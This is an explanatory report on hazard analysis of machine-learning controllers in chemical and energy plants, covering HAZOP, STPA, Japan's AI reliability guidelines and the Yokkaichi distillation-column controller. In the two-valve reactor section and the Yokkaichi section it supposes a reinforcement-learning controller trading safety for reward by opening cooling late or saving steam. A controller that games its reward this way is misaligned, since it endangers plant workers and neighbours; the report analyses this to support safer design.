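# Published hazard analyses of machine-learning control in chemical, energy and nuclear facilities

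## How hazards are analysed in a plant, and what a learned controller changes

In chemical plants, refineries, power networks and nuclear reactors, computers read instruments and adjust valves, pumps and heaters to keep temperatures, pressures and flows within limits. A hazard analysis is a structured search for ways such a plant could hurt people, wreck equipment or release something dangerous. Engineers carry it out when they design the plant and again when they change it. They developed the usual methods for plants in which a person had written every rule the control computer followed. A learned controller is instead fitted to data or trained in a simulator to map measurements to actions. A few published studies apply the usual methods, or close variants of them, to learned controllers in chemical plants, reactors and energy systems.

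### A reactor with two valves

Teachers of hazard analysis often use one small chemical reactor as their example. In Thomas's *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, a set of slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), a toxic catalyst flows into the reactor through one valve, and the reaction makes heat and pressure. Cooling water flows through a second valve to a condenser, which removes the heat. A computer opens and closes both valves. An operator starts and stops the process and watches a display of the plant's status.

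A reaction's heat production can rise exponentially with temperature, while the reactor's cooling capacity rises only linearly, according to a bulletin on chemical accidents from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Above some temperature, the cooling cannot keep up even with the water valve fully open, and the reaction runs away, so opening the valve late may not help.

A plant has many such loops, built from the same few kinds of part, which HSE, the British safety regulator, classifies in its guidance on control systems. Sensors measure the process, and actuators, mostly valves and motors, change it. In a large plant, the logic between them is usually a distributed control system (DCS), the computers that run the routine loops and the operators' screens. Alarms alert the operator when a value leaves its normal range. Separate protection acts when control has failed. A trip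 shuts equipment down when a value passes a safe limit. An interlock, in HSE's stricter usage, blocks a command that could start a hazard, such as opening the catalyst valve with no water flowing, though people in plants often use the word for trips too. The last protection is the relief valve, a mechanical device that opens at a set pressure so that the vessel does not burst.

HSE tells assessors to treat a control system failure as something that starts an accident, and not to count the system as a defence against one. The owner may not claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour for the system, or about one failure in eleven years. The protection must be independent enough to work when the control system fails.

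The reactor in the slides comes from a real accident in England. *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety* (Leveson and Stephanopoulos, 2014) retells an account of it by the safety engineer Trevor Kletz. The computer's specification required it to leave every output unchanged and sound an alarm if a fault signal arrived from anywhere in the plant. A gearbox signalled low oil just after catalyst had gone into the reactor, when the cooling flow had only begun to rise. The computer sounded the alarm and held its outputs, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, and the relief valve opened and released the contents into the air. Nothing had broken, and the computer and the relief valve had both worked as specified.

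### HAZOP

The NSW Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011), written for hazardous industry in the Australian state of New South Wales, describe how to carry out a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. Five to eight people meet, including design engineers, operating staff and a chair who knows the method and is independent of the operator. They start from the piping and instrumentation diagram, which shows the plant's lines, vessels, valves and instruments. The designer picks one line and explains its purpose and how it should behave.

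The chair then takes the team through a list of guide words such as "more", "less", "no" and "reverse". Each guide word is combined with a quantity to describe a deviation, such as "less flow". For each deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are enough. If they are not, the secretary records the problem and who will deal with it. The meeting is for finding problems, so solving them can wait. After the last guide word, someone highlights the line on the drawing to mark it as finished, and the team moves on to the next line.

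The output is a worksheet. In a reactor exercise that the University of Michigan (2021) sets its engineering students, the columns are deviation, causes, consequences, safeguards and recommendations, and one row concerns less or no cooling water. For the two-valve reactor such a row might read:

| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less flow of cooling water to the condenser | Valve sticks; pump loses pressure; line blocks; controller output too low | Reactor overheats, pressure rises, relief valve discharges toxic contents | High-temperature alarm; relief valve (protects the vessel, not the neighbours) | Measure the water flow itself and alarm on low flow; shut the catalyst valve automatically when the flow is low |

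The advice to measure flow directly follows HSE, which prefers this to relying on a signal that the pump has stopped, since a pump can run without delivering anything.

A team can list "controller output too low" in the row as one of four causes and analyse it no further. Rodríguez and Díaz, in *System theory based hazard analysis applied to the process industry*, trace HAZOP to the chemical company ICI in the 1960s and describe it as systematic and easy to apply. One weakness they list is that it has no means of assessing hazards that arise from interactions between different parts of a system. Kletz's accident arose from such an interaction. No pipe runs from the gearbox to the condenser, so a team working line by line would have had little reason to consider them together.

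### CHAZOP

A control HAZOP, or CHAZOP, applies HAZOP's questions to the control system's signals, computers, software and power supplies instead of to the pipes. exida, a firm specialising in automation safety, describes it as an adaptation of HAZOP for existing or planned control and computer systems. *Engineering Technical Hazard Study* (2025), a standard from the Queensland water utility Seqwater, lists it as a separate study. The depth of analysis varies. *Advanced Aspects of HAZOP Study*, a chapter of the handbook *HAZOP: Guide to Best Practice*, covers both an "enhanced" HAZOP and a CHAZOP proper, which examines the computer system in full.

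The team divides the control system into parts (input signals, processors, networks, output signals, power) and takes each part through a list of failures. HSE's guidance gives a fair idea of what belongs on the list: loss of main power or of power to the inputs and outputs, a signal that is out of range or short-circuited, a failed processor, lost communication. For each failure the team works forward to the valves and asks where they would end up and whether anyone would notice. The output is again a worksheet, and a row for the reactor might read:

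| Deviation | Causes | Consequences | Safeguards | Recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output to the water valve frozen at its last value | Processor halts; network link drops; output card fails; program holds outputs on a fault signal | If catalyst has just gone in, cooling stays low and the reactor overheats | Alarm on controller fault; relief valve | Define a safe position for each valve on a fault (water open, catalyst shut); add a high-temperature trip outside the control computer |

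The fourth cause is the one behind the accident Kletz described. A team that considered only hardware failures would miss it, because the program was following its specification when it froze the output.

### STPA

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands. It grew out of work by Nancy Leveson at MIT, who holds that accidents come from inadequate control and that a broken part is only one cause of it. Leveson and Thomas (2018) divide the method into four steps in their handbook.

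In step one, the analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions around the system. For the reactor, Thomas lists deaths from toxic exposure and economic loss as losses, and release of the toxic chemical and inability to make the product as hazards.

Step two produces a control structure, a diagram of functions rather than wiring. It shows who commands what and what information comes back. The operator is at the top, followed by the computer, the valves and the reactor, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up.

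In step three, the analyst identifies when each command would lead to a hazard and lists these cases as unsafe control actions. They fall into four types: the command is missing, it comes when it should not, it comes at the wrong moment or in the wrong order, or it stops too soon or goes on too long. Every entry has to state its context, since closing the water valve on an empty reactor harms nobody. Thomas's entries for the water valve are below. The second concerns the command to close the valve, and the others concern the command to open it.

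| Kind | Unsafe control action | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | Computer does not open the water valve when the catalyst valve is open | Must open the water valve whenever the catalyst valve is open |
| Given | Computer closes the water valve while the catalyst valve is open | Must not close the water valve while the catalyst valve is open |
| Wrong time | Computer opens the water valve more than X seconds after the catalyst valve | Must open the water valve within X seconds of the catalyst valve |
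| Stopped too soon | Computer stops opening the water valve too soon when the catalyst valve is open | Must keep opening the water valve until the cooling flow is sufficient |

Reversing an entry gives the constraint in the right-hand column. Thomas writes out the first three constraints, and the fourth follows the same pattern. The value of X must be worked out from the chemistry.

In step four, analysts look for reasons why the computer might issue an unsafe command, or why a good command might have no effect. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) shows a controller as two parts, a process model that stores a picture of the plant's state and a control algorithm that uses that picture to choose a command. This limits the possible causes to wrong or late feedback, an incorrect process model, a flaw in the algorithm, or a valve that did not move. The output is a list of loss scenarios, each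 with design requirements.

In Kletz's accident, which belongs in the fourth row of the table, the catalyst had been added and the water valve had begun to open, but it stopped opening too soon. An analyst can write that row without thinking of the gearbox, but still has to find the hold rule in step four, or the constraint will not be put into practice.

STPA is also designed to be more pessimistic than HAZOP. A HAZOP team stops considering a deviation once it judges the safeguards sufficient. Leveson and Thomas tell STPA analysts to list an unsafe action even if a safeguard exists, because the safeguard may fail.

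Most plant valves can be partly open, so Rodríguez and Díaz add "more" and "less" to the kinds of unsafe action in STPA. Leveson and Thomas include too much and too little under commands wrongly given, so the difference is mostly one of classification. Rodríguez and Díaz give the example of a polymerisation reactor with one cooling valve and two feeds, each of which can be in four states: as required, more, less or none. The table therefore has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rows. Eighteen are hazardous, and in all of them both feeds are flowing and the cooling is low or absent. A HAZOP would flag the lost cooling too, but the table also shows that shutting the feeds avoids the hazard. The tables can be large, with 243 rows for a reactor with five control valves. Applying HAZOP's guide word "other than" also identified the case of water in an oil line, which had no place in their STPA table. These examples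 do not establish which method finds more hazards in practice.

### A learned controller in the same reactor

Suppose the owner replaces the reactor's program with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. Over many thousands of simulated batches, training adjusted the network's parameters to favour the valve movements that earned the most reward. The network receives the same measurements as the old program and moves the same two valves.

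Much of the analysis still applies with a learned controller. Less cooling flow is as dangerous as before, an output can still freeze, and all four unsafe control actions keep the same wording, because none of these depends on how the computer arrives at its commands. Difficulties arise when analysts look for causes.

Kletz's hold rule was a bad one, but it was written in a specification, so someone could have read it and asked what would happen if the fault came just after the catalyst was added. A neural network has no written rule to check in this way. Thomas draws the process model and control algorithm as separate boxes, but in a network they are merged in the fitted numbers, and nobody can identify which numbers amount to "hold". The network might have kept opening the water valve whatever the gearbox did, and so done better than the program, but an analyst could not establish that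 by reading it. Running the network to find out is possible and useful, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 64 rows above came from only three quantities with four coarse states each, while ten measurements with ten bands each give ten billion combinations, even ignoring the order of events.

Some of the causes now lie in the controller's training, outside the plant. Records from a well-run plant contain few batches in which cooling came late, so a controller fitted to them has had little chance to learn recovery. With reinforcement learning, the analyst also has to study the reward. Suppose the reward rises with product, falls with water use, and drops by a penalty P whenever the reactor overheats. If opening the water late uses less water, adding c to the reward per batch before any penalty, and raises the chance of overheating by p, then opening late gives a higher average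 reward whenever c > pP. Training would then push the controller into the third row of the table even with no equipment fault. The STPA constraint requires the water to open within X seconds whatever the saving, whereas a finite penalty allows the controller to open it late if the saving is large enough.

A learned controller also has a trained range, the set of operating conditions in the data or simulations from which it learned. With a hand-written rule such as "open the water valve in proportion to the temperature", engineers can foresee that the valve will open fully even at a temperature higher than any seen before. A fitted function's output is constrained by the examples within the trained range, but outside it the output may be unpredictable. This is a particular problem for a HAZOP, because the team uses guide words like "no" and "reverse" to consider conditions that the plant should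 never reach, and those are the conditions least likely to be in the data.

A hazard study also describes a design at one date. Seqwater requires a study for every new or modified design. The energy company Hydro Tasmania's procedure, *Hazard & Operability Study* (2026), covers changes to control and automation, including software and firmware changes to programmable logic controllers. Retraining ought to count as a modification by the logic of these two procedures, since it can alter every response of a learned controller even when the drawings, wiring and program code stay the same. A controller that retrains continually is harder to classify this way because no single date marks the change. The closest existing practice may be the "Delta HAZOP" in the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) guidance *Effective revalidation of risk assessments*, in which a team looks for gradual changes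 that have built up. Researchers have also begun to adapt STPA to learning systems.

### Advisory mode and closed-loop mode

The hazard analysis depends a good deal on whether a person approves each of the controller's actions. In advisory mode, the learned system suggests a setting and a person decides whether to enter it. In closed-loop mode, its output goes to the plant without that approval, either straight to the valves or as target values that the DCS follows. HSE makes the same distinction in its guidance, which is old enough to refer mainly to "expert systems". It describes such systems as normally supporting operators, but calls a learning system in direct control of a process "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks.

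Advisory mode is probably much the safer of the two, but the hazard analysis still has to include the learned system. Leveson and Stephanopoulos reject the common argument that advisory software is not safety-critical, because the software is still part of the control loop and its errors can lead to accidents. An operator who has had good advice for three hundred nights may well enter the next suggestion without much thought. HSE assumes that when a safety action is needed, even in a well-designed system, an operator will fail to take the correct one one time in ten, or one in a hundred at best. Spotting a subtly bad recommendation while no alarm is sounding is presumably harder. Leveson and Stephanopoulos add that a person who supervises an automated controller needs a mental model of the controller as well as of the plant. Such a model is difficult to form when nobody can read the controller's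 logic.

In closed-loop mode, the operator no longer approves the controller's commands, but the other defences remain. A trip or relief valve works regardless of where a bad command came from, provided it shares nothing important with the learned system. A poor controller will trigger those defences more often, though, so the analyst needs to estimate how often. HSE wants the rate of dangerous control failures to be based on operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis or industry data, but a newly trained network has no operating record.

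### What counts as a published hazard analysis

A published hazard analysis of a learned controller is a public document in which analysts use a stated method to examine an identified process and its controller, real or simulated, and record what could go wrong and why, or what would stop it. The document need not be called a HAZOP or STPA, but it must show the individual hazards.

Papers on using AI to carry out HAZOPs fall outside this definition, although a search for both terms will return them. In these papers, the AI helps fill in the worksheet, and the plant under study may have entirely conventional control.

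A reliability assessment estimates how often something will fail to meet its specification. The NSW Department of Planning treats it as a follow-up to the HAZOP, for cases where the team needs to know whether a risk justifies a major design change. Leveson and Stephanopoulos argue that safety and reliability are different properties, and the English reactor supports this because every part of it met its specification when it vented its contents.

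Performance tests measure how steadily a controller holds a temperature, or how much steam it saves, under conditions that someone chose or that happened to occur. A month of smooth running is weak evidence of how the controller would handle low cooling flow if the flow never fell during that month.

Vendors' safety statements are the documents most easily mistaken for hazard analyses. They typically list protective features, such as limits on the output, a fallback to the old controller, and a button that lets the operator take over. These may be excellent safeguards, but a HAZOP worksheet also lists deviations, causes and consequences, which would still have to be written.

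## Japan's guidelines for assessing AI in petroleum and chemical plants

Japan has had an official procedure for assessing machine-learning systems in plants since November 2020. The current version is *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. The Council consists of the industry ministry, the labour ministry and the national fire agency. Companies have published assessments under the guidelines for two closed-loop systems, one on a distillation column at Yokkaichi that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, and one on butadiene and crude oil units at Kawasaki.

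The Council wrote the guidelines because plant owners were trying machine learning but hesitated to rely on it. One owner told interviewers that the company would leave only non-critical equipment to AI, then conceded that unimportant equipment may not need maintaining at all. A working group of academics, safety institutes and companies drafted the guidelines between April 2020 and March 2021. Its members included staff of ENEOS, Preferred Networks, JSR and Yokogawa, the four companies behind the Kawasaki and Yokkaichi assessments. Their involvement brought practical knowledge into the guidelines, but it also means these companies applied rules they had helped write.

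Owners do not have to use the procedure. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency sent the second edition to local authorities on 30 March 2021 with a notice, *プラント保安分野における AI信頼性評価ガイドラインの改定について* (2021), which has the legal status of advice. The Council's list of frequently asked questions mentions one firmer legal link, a 2020 notification under the High Pressure Gas Safety Act. Under it, plants may use AI in certain inspections and are told to take care of safety by consulting material such as the guidelines.

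### Three layers of quality

The Council took its three-layer structure from a general guideline on machine-learning quality by AIST, Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. Quality in use is what the whole system should achieve for its users. External quality is what the machine-learning component must output for the system to achieve that. Internal quality covers how the developers choose data, train and test the model, and maintain it in service.

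Every item in the upper two layers falls under either risk avoidance or performance. Risk avoidance concerns the harm a single wrong output could do, and performance concerns good results on average over a long time. AIST has a third heading, fairness, which the Council dropped because plant components assess equipment, not citizens. For a system that optimizes a plant's operation, a risk-avoidance item at the level of use might be to keep the equipment within its safe operating limits. The matching external item is to keep the component's settings within the corresponding range. A performance item might be to raise production by some percentage.

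Engineers first write these items in words. Numerical targets, such as accuracy, come after the developers have seen the data and trial results. The FAQ discourages "zero errors" as a target, since no amount of data makes a learned component right every time.

Each external item then receives a level. The level for performance is 2 if meeting the target is mandatory or the target is very demanding, 1 if the target only has to be met on a best-effort basis, and 0 if the developers are still finding out what to measure. The level for risk avoidance takes more work to determine.

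### Setting the AISL

The level of risk avoidance, or AISL, can be 0, 0.1, 0.2 or 1. The numbering comes from the safety integrity levels (SILs) in the international functional safety standards, which engineers follow when they design automatic shutdowns and other protection. SILs range from 1, the least strict, to 4. A SIL 1 function that is rarely needed may fail between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed.

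AISL 1 corresponds to SIL 1. Below SIL 1, the standards call for only ordinary quality control, but machine learning has no established quality control methods, so AIST divided the range below AISL 1 into AISL 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The Council forbids owners to give a machine-learning component a safety function of SIL 2 or above. Reaching AISL 1 does not by itself qualify a component for a SIL 1 safety function, because the component would still have to conform to the standards.

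Engineers can find a level quickly by looking up the worst harm from a misjudgement and a person's chance of stopping it in a table. A star means the table cannot determine the level, and the engineers must carry out a full SIL assessment or change the design.

| Harm from a misjudgement | Output acts on the plant directly | Person confirms the component's decision | Person decides, with the output as information |
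|---|---|---|---|
| Death, disabling injury, many serious injuries, or direct damage of 100 million yen or more | * | * | * |
| Other injuries needing treatment, or direct damage of 10 million yen or more | * | * | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or direct damage under 10 million yen | * | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| As above, but the people at risk can easily avoid it | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and negligible damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

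Direct damage includes repair, cleaning, disposal and emergency response. Including lost production is optional. The table has no entry for the likelihood of a misjudgement because the Council assumes it is high throughout.

Two kinds of protection can lower the level, at different points in the procedure. An external safety mechanism is ordinary software or hardware that monitors the component's output and limits or overrides it. An independent safety system, such as an interlock or an emergency shutdown, acts on the plant whatever the component does. Engineers may take an independent system into account when choosing the table row, provided they have shown its reliability under the functional safety standards.

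The whole procedure runs as follows:

1. The engineers decide whether the plant's safety systems need a new SIL assessment. Equipment under the functional safety standards normally does. It does not if a HAZOP or similar study has already confirmed the plant's safety, or if independent systems keep the plant safe despite any misjudgement. If a new assessment is needed, they go to step 4.
2. Otherwise they read a level from the table. A star sends them to step 4 or back to the design.
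3. If an external safety mechanism is always running and meets the standards, they lower the level by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1.
4. In a SIL assessment, they work out how much of the safety function falls to the component. If the answer is SIL 2 or more, they must redesign the system.
5. They convert the result. SIL 1 becomes AISL 1. "No SIL" becomes the level in the table, or 0.2 if the table has a star.

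Suppose a learned controller runs the two-valve reactor in closed-loop mode. With no other protection, opening the water valve late could release toxic gas and kill people, so the controller goes in the top row with a star. The owner therefore installs an independent high-temperature trip that shuts the catalyst valve and fully opens the water valve. Nobody is hurt after a trip, but cleaning the vessel and disposing of the batch costs 4 million yen.

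That moves the controller down to the third row, where the closed-loop column still has a star, so the engineers carry out a SIL assessment. They find that the trip performs the whole safety function and the controller needs no SIL. The AISL is therefore 0.2 under the conversion rule. A limiter on the valve commands would not reduce it, because the one-step reduction does not apply to starred entries. If an operator confirmed every command, the table would give 0.2 directly, and the limiter would reduce it to 0.1. If the operator made the decisions and used the controller's output only as information, the level would be 0.1, or 0 with the limiter.

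The network is identical in all these versions, but its AISL depends on the system around it. The Council intends this, because a plant's safety should not depend heavily on a component that cannot be perfect. The approach is sound engineering, and it makes closed-loop mode hard to justify unless the remaining harm is trivial.

It also assumes that the surrounding protection stays as good as before. For example, if a trip fails on one demand in a hundred and the old controller needed it once in ten years, both would fail together about once in a thousand years. If a new controller needs the trip every month, both would fail together about once in eight years. A thorough SIL assessment would include the demand rate, but the table does not, so an owner who reached AISL 0 through the table alone could miss the change.

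### What the level demands of developers

The AISL and the performance level together determine the level of internal quality that developers must meet. AISL 0.1 or performance level 1 requires internal quality level 1, AISL 0.2 or performance level 2 requires level 2, and AISL 1 requires level 3. If these requirements differ, the higher one applies, so the reactor controller at AISL 0.2 needs level 2 even if its owner treats the production target as a best effort.

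Internal quality has eight parts, which are the same for every application:

| Internal quality | What the developers must do |
|---|---|
| Sufficiency of requirement analysis | Identify the situations the component will meet in use, and those it will not handle |
| Coverage for distinguished problem cases | Plan data for each risky situation and for combinations of them |
| Coverage of datasets | Collect enough data for every planned situation |
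| Uniformity of datasets | Keep each situation about as frequent in the data as in real operation |
| Correctness of the trained model | Obtain the expected outputs on the prepared data |
| Stability of the trained model | Obtain similar outputs for inputs that lie close to the data but not in it |
| Reliability of underlying software systems | Choose dependable software for training and for running the model |
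| Maintainability of qualities in use | Preserve the other qualities through ageing, repairs and retraining |

The requirements are much stricter at higher levels. For stability, developers at level 1 must record the usual precautions against overfitting, such as cross-validation. At level 2, they must also test the model on data with a little noise added. At level 3, they must give a formal guarantee of how the model behaves near its data. The Council could cite only methods for this that researchers were still developing.

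The Council acknowledges that two of the eight parts, uniformity and coverage, conflict. A uniform dataset contains few batches with late cooling, but good coverage requires many. The Council tells developers to balance the two, and to consider concentrating on rare cases if they have too little data on them.

The Council treats a level as achieved when, for that level, the developers have met each requirement or explained why it does not apply. The value of a published record therefore depends a good deal on these explanations.

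### What remains for the HAZOP

The second edition's main clarification is about the plant's existing hazard studies. The Fire and Disaster Management Agency's *Revision of Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability* lists it first among the changes and names HAZOP and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). In an FMEA, engineers list the ways each component can fail and trace the effects.

Under the guidelines, a HAZOP or FMEA can make a new SIL assessment unnecessary at step 1. The Liaison Council gives three examples of when this applies: the team found no dangerous scenarios, the learned system neither starts a dangerous scenario nor passes one on, or the plant has a sufficiently reliable automatic shutdown. The study also helps the engineers choose the row of the AISL table, but they may use only results that they can properly justify.

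The HAZOP team still has to find the deviations, work out their consequences and judge the safeguards. The AI assessors then use those results to determine how much the plant's safety depends on the AI component's output, and how carefully the developers must build and test the component.

The guidelines do not always require developers to analyse why a network might command too little cooling. At level 1, developers need only record the main causes of poor quality, such as a change of season or product. At level 2, they must analyse the risks with some engineering thoroughness, reusing an existing fault tree (a diagram that traces an accident back to its possible causes) or STPA if there is one. The checklist makes a SIL assessment and an analysis of that kind mandatory only at level 3. A level 1 component can therefore satisfy the guidelines even if nobody has systematically examined which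 of its commands would be unsafe.

A HAZOP that predates the learned controller is out of date. The Council says that owners must manage the changes that a new component brings, but the guidelines don't explain how. They also leave out hardware failures, other software, operators' procedures and cyber security. An owner who follows every step still has to revise the HAZOP by other means, and could easily assume that the old one is still valid.

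### Optimization of operation

The Council works through five model applications, three for maintenance and two for operation. Only one of them, "optimization of operation", concerns a component that proposes how to run the plant. One example of this application is a refinery switching crude oils. Roughly every three days, an experienced operator spends about half a day on the switch, adjusting more than ten settings at once, and a mistake can damage equipment. The engineering company Chiyoda used reinforcement learning and a plant simulator to build a system that suggests the settings.

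The model application assumes this kind of training because a real plant supplies too few measurements near the upper limits of its equipment. It also assumes that the AI runs in advisory mode, that a separate check monitors both the settings and the condition of the equipment, and that alarms and an emergency shutdown work independently. Under these assumptions, the Council assigns no SIL and an AISL between 0 and 0.2, and warns that similar systems may receive different ratings.

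An owner planning closed-loop mode cannot use that result, because the controller belongs in the strictest column of the table. The Liaison Council expected such systems to come later. A diagram in its slides, *プラント保安分野ＡＩ信頼性評価ガイドライン及び活用事例集について*, shows AI eventually judging and responding by itself, with a note that for now it will mainly support people. The FAQ advises companies that plan to remove the person later to consider in advance how the AISL would rise.

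Most of the Council's advice on optimizers concerns the range of conditions covered in training. Developers should verify the simulator thoroughly and check that their data include disturbances such as weather. If the component learns from experienced operators, they should make sure the cases are selected without bias. They must test the component before start-up, even if it will continue learning in service. During operation, the owner should keep raw materials within the expected range, monitor the suggested optimum continuously, and update the model whenever equipment or procedures change. The Council also recommends limiting the component's output range, because optimizing a target to the limit can make the plant less stable.

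Under the guidelines, developers need not minimize the number of dangerous outputs if a safety mechanism and the operator would stop a dangerous setting. This is reasonable for settings outside the safe range. But the model application's only risk-avoidance item concerns that range, and a command within it can still be wrong at a given moment. In the two-valve reactor, a water valve one-fifth open is fine before the catalyst goes in but dangerous just afterwards. A limiter with fixed bounds would allow that setting. The separate check on equipment condition might catch the problem if it acts early enough.

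Other answers in the FAQ are relevant to larger installations. A vendor cannot set the AISL alone, because only the plant's owner can assess what a misjudgement would do there. Two learned systems do not count as backups for each other. If one learned system feeds another, the engineers assess each separately and give the connection no special treatment. This last rule is a weakness, because a small error in a forecast could cause a large error in the optimizer that uses the forecast, and neither assessment would show this.

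### Use since 2021 and a nuclear version

The second edition came with worked records from real projects. The Liaison Council's *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) condenses these into seven cases. Other bodies have since borrowed the record template. Japan's National Institute of Technology and Evaluation (NITE, 2022) proposed that applicants whose AI technology had not yet been tried in the field should check themselves against it. For systems with field data, NITE preferred to examine the rate of wrong judgements and made the guidelines optional.

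Kawai, Onodera and colleagues (2024) proposed a nuclear-plant version of the guidelines in *Development of basic concept of quality management of the use of AI/ML*. They work at the reactor builder Hitachi-GE, the firm Nuclear Engineering, the University of Tokyo and Mitsubishi Research Institute, which had run the secretariat for the original guidelines. They aim to help bring machine learning into existing and new types of reactor.

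The draft keeps the three layers of quality but changes how engineers determine the AISL, because the kinds and levels of risk in nuclear power do not always match those in other industries. The quick table still combines severity with a person's chance of avoiding the harm. Some change was probably unavoidable, since the top row of the original table starts at one death or 100 million yen of damage and so cannot distinguish a serious accident at a chemical plant from a reactor accident. Kawai and colleagues had not yet tried the method on actual AI systems, which they named as the next step. Their paper proposes an assessment method and contains no hazard findings for any reactor.

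The second edition of the plant guidelines still appears to be the latest in 2026, although the Council promised to keep revising it. Its ban on SIL 2 functions reflects the international discussion as of March 2021. AIST, meanwhile, has updated the parent document. The English second edition, *Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline* (2022), adds the adequacy of data, for a total of nine internal qualities. The latest work from AIQMI, the quality initiative that AIST hosts, is *WG2 2025 年度 課題対策事例集* (2026), which begins with how to evaluate generative AI.

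## The butadiene distillation column at Yokkaichi

On 17 January 2022, a controller that Yokogawa had built with reinforcement learning began operating two valves on a distillation column at JSR's chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Yokogawa also supplied the plant's distributed control system. That April, JSR sold its synthetic rubber business, including the plant, to ENEOS, and the business became ENEOS Materials. ENEOS Materials reports that the controller was still operating the valves in 2026. JSR and Yokogawa had assessed the controller under the Japanese guidelines, but that assessment, published in March 2021, covered a version that only advised the operators.

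### Why operators worked the valves by hand

A distillation column separates liquids that boil at different temperatures. Heat boils the mixture, vapour rich in the more volatile substances rises, and the rest collects as liquid lower down. At Yokkaichi the product is butadiene, and the substances mixed with it boil at nearly the same temperature, so the separation needs tight control. The column runs on waste heat, which costs little, and steam, which costs more. More heat generally boils off more liquid and lowers the level in a column.

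A fluctuating liquid level can spoil the butadiene, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an account of the project on the company's website. The operators therefore had to hold the level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Rain and snow made this harder by suddenly changing the air temperature, and the composition of the feed varied from day to day.

Most of the plant already ran automatically. The standard method is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adjusts a valve according to the size of the error, how it has built up over time and how fast it is changing. Many plants add advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model of the process to set targets for the PID loops. Staff had tried and failed to automate the two valves with the DCS and with APC. Yokogawa (2022), in a joint press release with JSR, says that, in general,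 PID cannot cope with several disturbances at once and APC is poor at handling rapid vaporisation and large changes in composition.

The operators checked the column every 15 minutes, day and night, and moved the valves if necessary, according to the industry ministry's *スマート保安先進事例集* (2022), a collection of cases in which companies used new technology for plant safety. The ministry's earlier collection, *スマート保安事例集* (2021), gives the expected saving from automation as about 70 person-days a year, or roughly one minute per check, assuming eight-hour days. The two valves had to work together, and staff told Yokogawa that a person cannot operate both at the same time, whereas the controller can.

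### The assessment of March 2021

Keiichiro Kobuchi of Yokogawa proposed the project in 2020. He knew Masataka Masutani, who ran production engineering at JSR, because both had sat on the committee that wrote the Japanese guidelines. Masutani's team suggested the butadiene column, and work began that August with a subsidy from the industry ministry.

Yokogawa used Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm it had developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The company had already tried FKDPP on a simulated vinyl acetate plant and on a training rig with three water tanks. Takamitsu Matsubara, a researcher at the institute, said in the 2022 release that FKDPP needs only a limited number of trials to learn, even with many sensors and valves.

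Seven months into the project, the Liaison Council published the companies' assessment as example 5-2 in its summary of seven cases. The controller in the example receives measurements such as the feed rate, temperature and amount of product. It calculates the settings that would save the most energy and shows them to the operator, who judges from experience whether they are reasonable and decides what to do. The companies set these requirements:

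| Type | What the whole system should achieve | What the learned component must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risk avoidance | Never take the equipment beyond its safe operating specifications | Keep its output within a range that corresponds to those specifications |
| Risk avoidance | Give stable output under various conditions | Predict operating settings with at least a certain accuracy |
| Performance | Use energy more efficiently than before | Suggest settings that keep an energy indicator above a certain level |

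Limiting the controller's output range is a sound safeguard, but the range is hard to choose. Safety specifications normally describe the state of the equipment, such as its pressure or liquid level, while the controller outputs two valve settings. Engineers have to work out which settings correspond to safe states, and these settings can change with the feed, the weather and the position of the other valve. Two settings that are each harmless could together give the column too little heat. The summary does not include the range or the method for deriving it.

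The accuracy requirement is harder to interpret, because a recommended valve setting can't be checked against a measurement. In another of the seven examples, the model predicts the thickness of pipe walls, and an inspector can check the prediction by measuring the pipe. The nearest equivalent for a valve setting is what the operators did at the time, but the project aimed to do better than they had.

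The developers trained the controller on simulator data and tested it on a year of data from the real column. The test exposed it to real weather, feeds and instruments, which a simulator may reproduce poorly. The test could reveal erratic or absurd suggestions, but it could not show how the column would have responded to the controller's settings. If the operators had set a valve at 40% and the controller would have chosen 60%, the measurements that follow are still those for 40%. Until someone applied the controller's settings to the plant, any evidence that it could hold the level had to come from the simulator, and the summary does not compare the simulator with the real column.

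The energy requirement also affects safety, because a reward for saving steam can favour riskier operation, as a reward for saving water could in the two-valve reactor. In Yokogawa (2023), a second joint release, Matsubara called the design of the reward function the key to reinforcement learning and recommended building knowledge of process control into it. Neither release includes the reward function, so an outsider cannot tell how much steam would have to be saved to justify a given chance of losing the level.

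Example 5-2 is thin as a hazard analysis. It identifies one dangerous outcome, operation beyond the safe specifications, and one specific safeguard, the output limit. Its system diagram shows interlocks and alarms only as generic examples. It gives no deviations, causes or AISL, and does not require the controller to recognise conditions outside its trained range. According to the Liaison Council's *信頼性評価実用例概要（7例）* (2021), the Japanese original of the summary, the companies' detailed answers belong in the completed record forms, which the Council published separately as 信頼性評価実用例実施記録.

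### From advice to direct control

According to the ministry's 2021 collection, JSR and Yokogawa planned to train the controller in the simulator, evaluate its safety, let operators use its output as a reference, and finally let it control the valves. Example 5-2 describes the third stage. The fourth stage puts the controller in the strictest column of the AISL table, so the published assessment does not apply to the system that has run since 2022.

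Yokogawa's engineers first built the simulator from the plant's piping and instrumentation diagrams and from design data such as pump capacities and sensor positions. FKDPP then learned by trial and error in the simulator.

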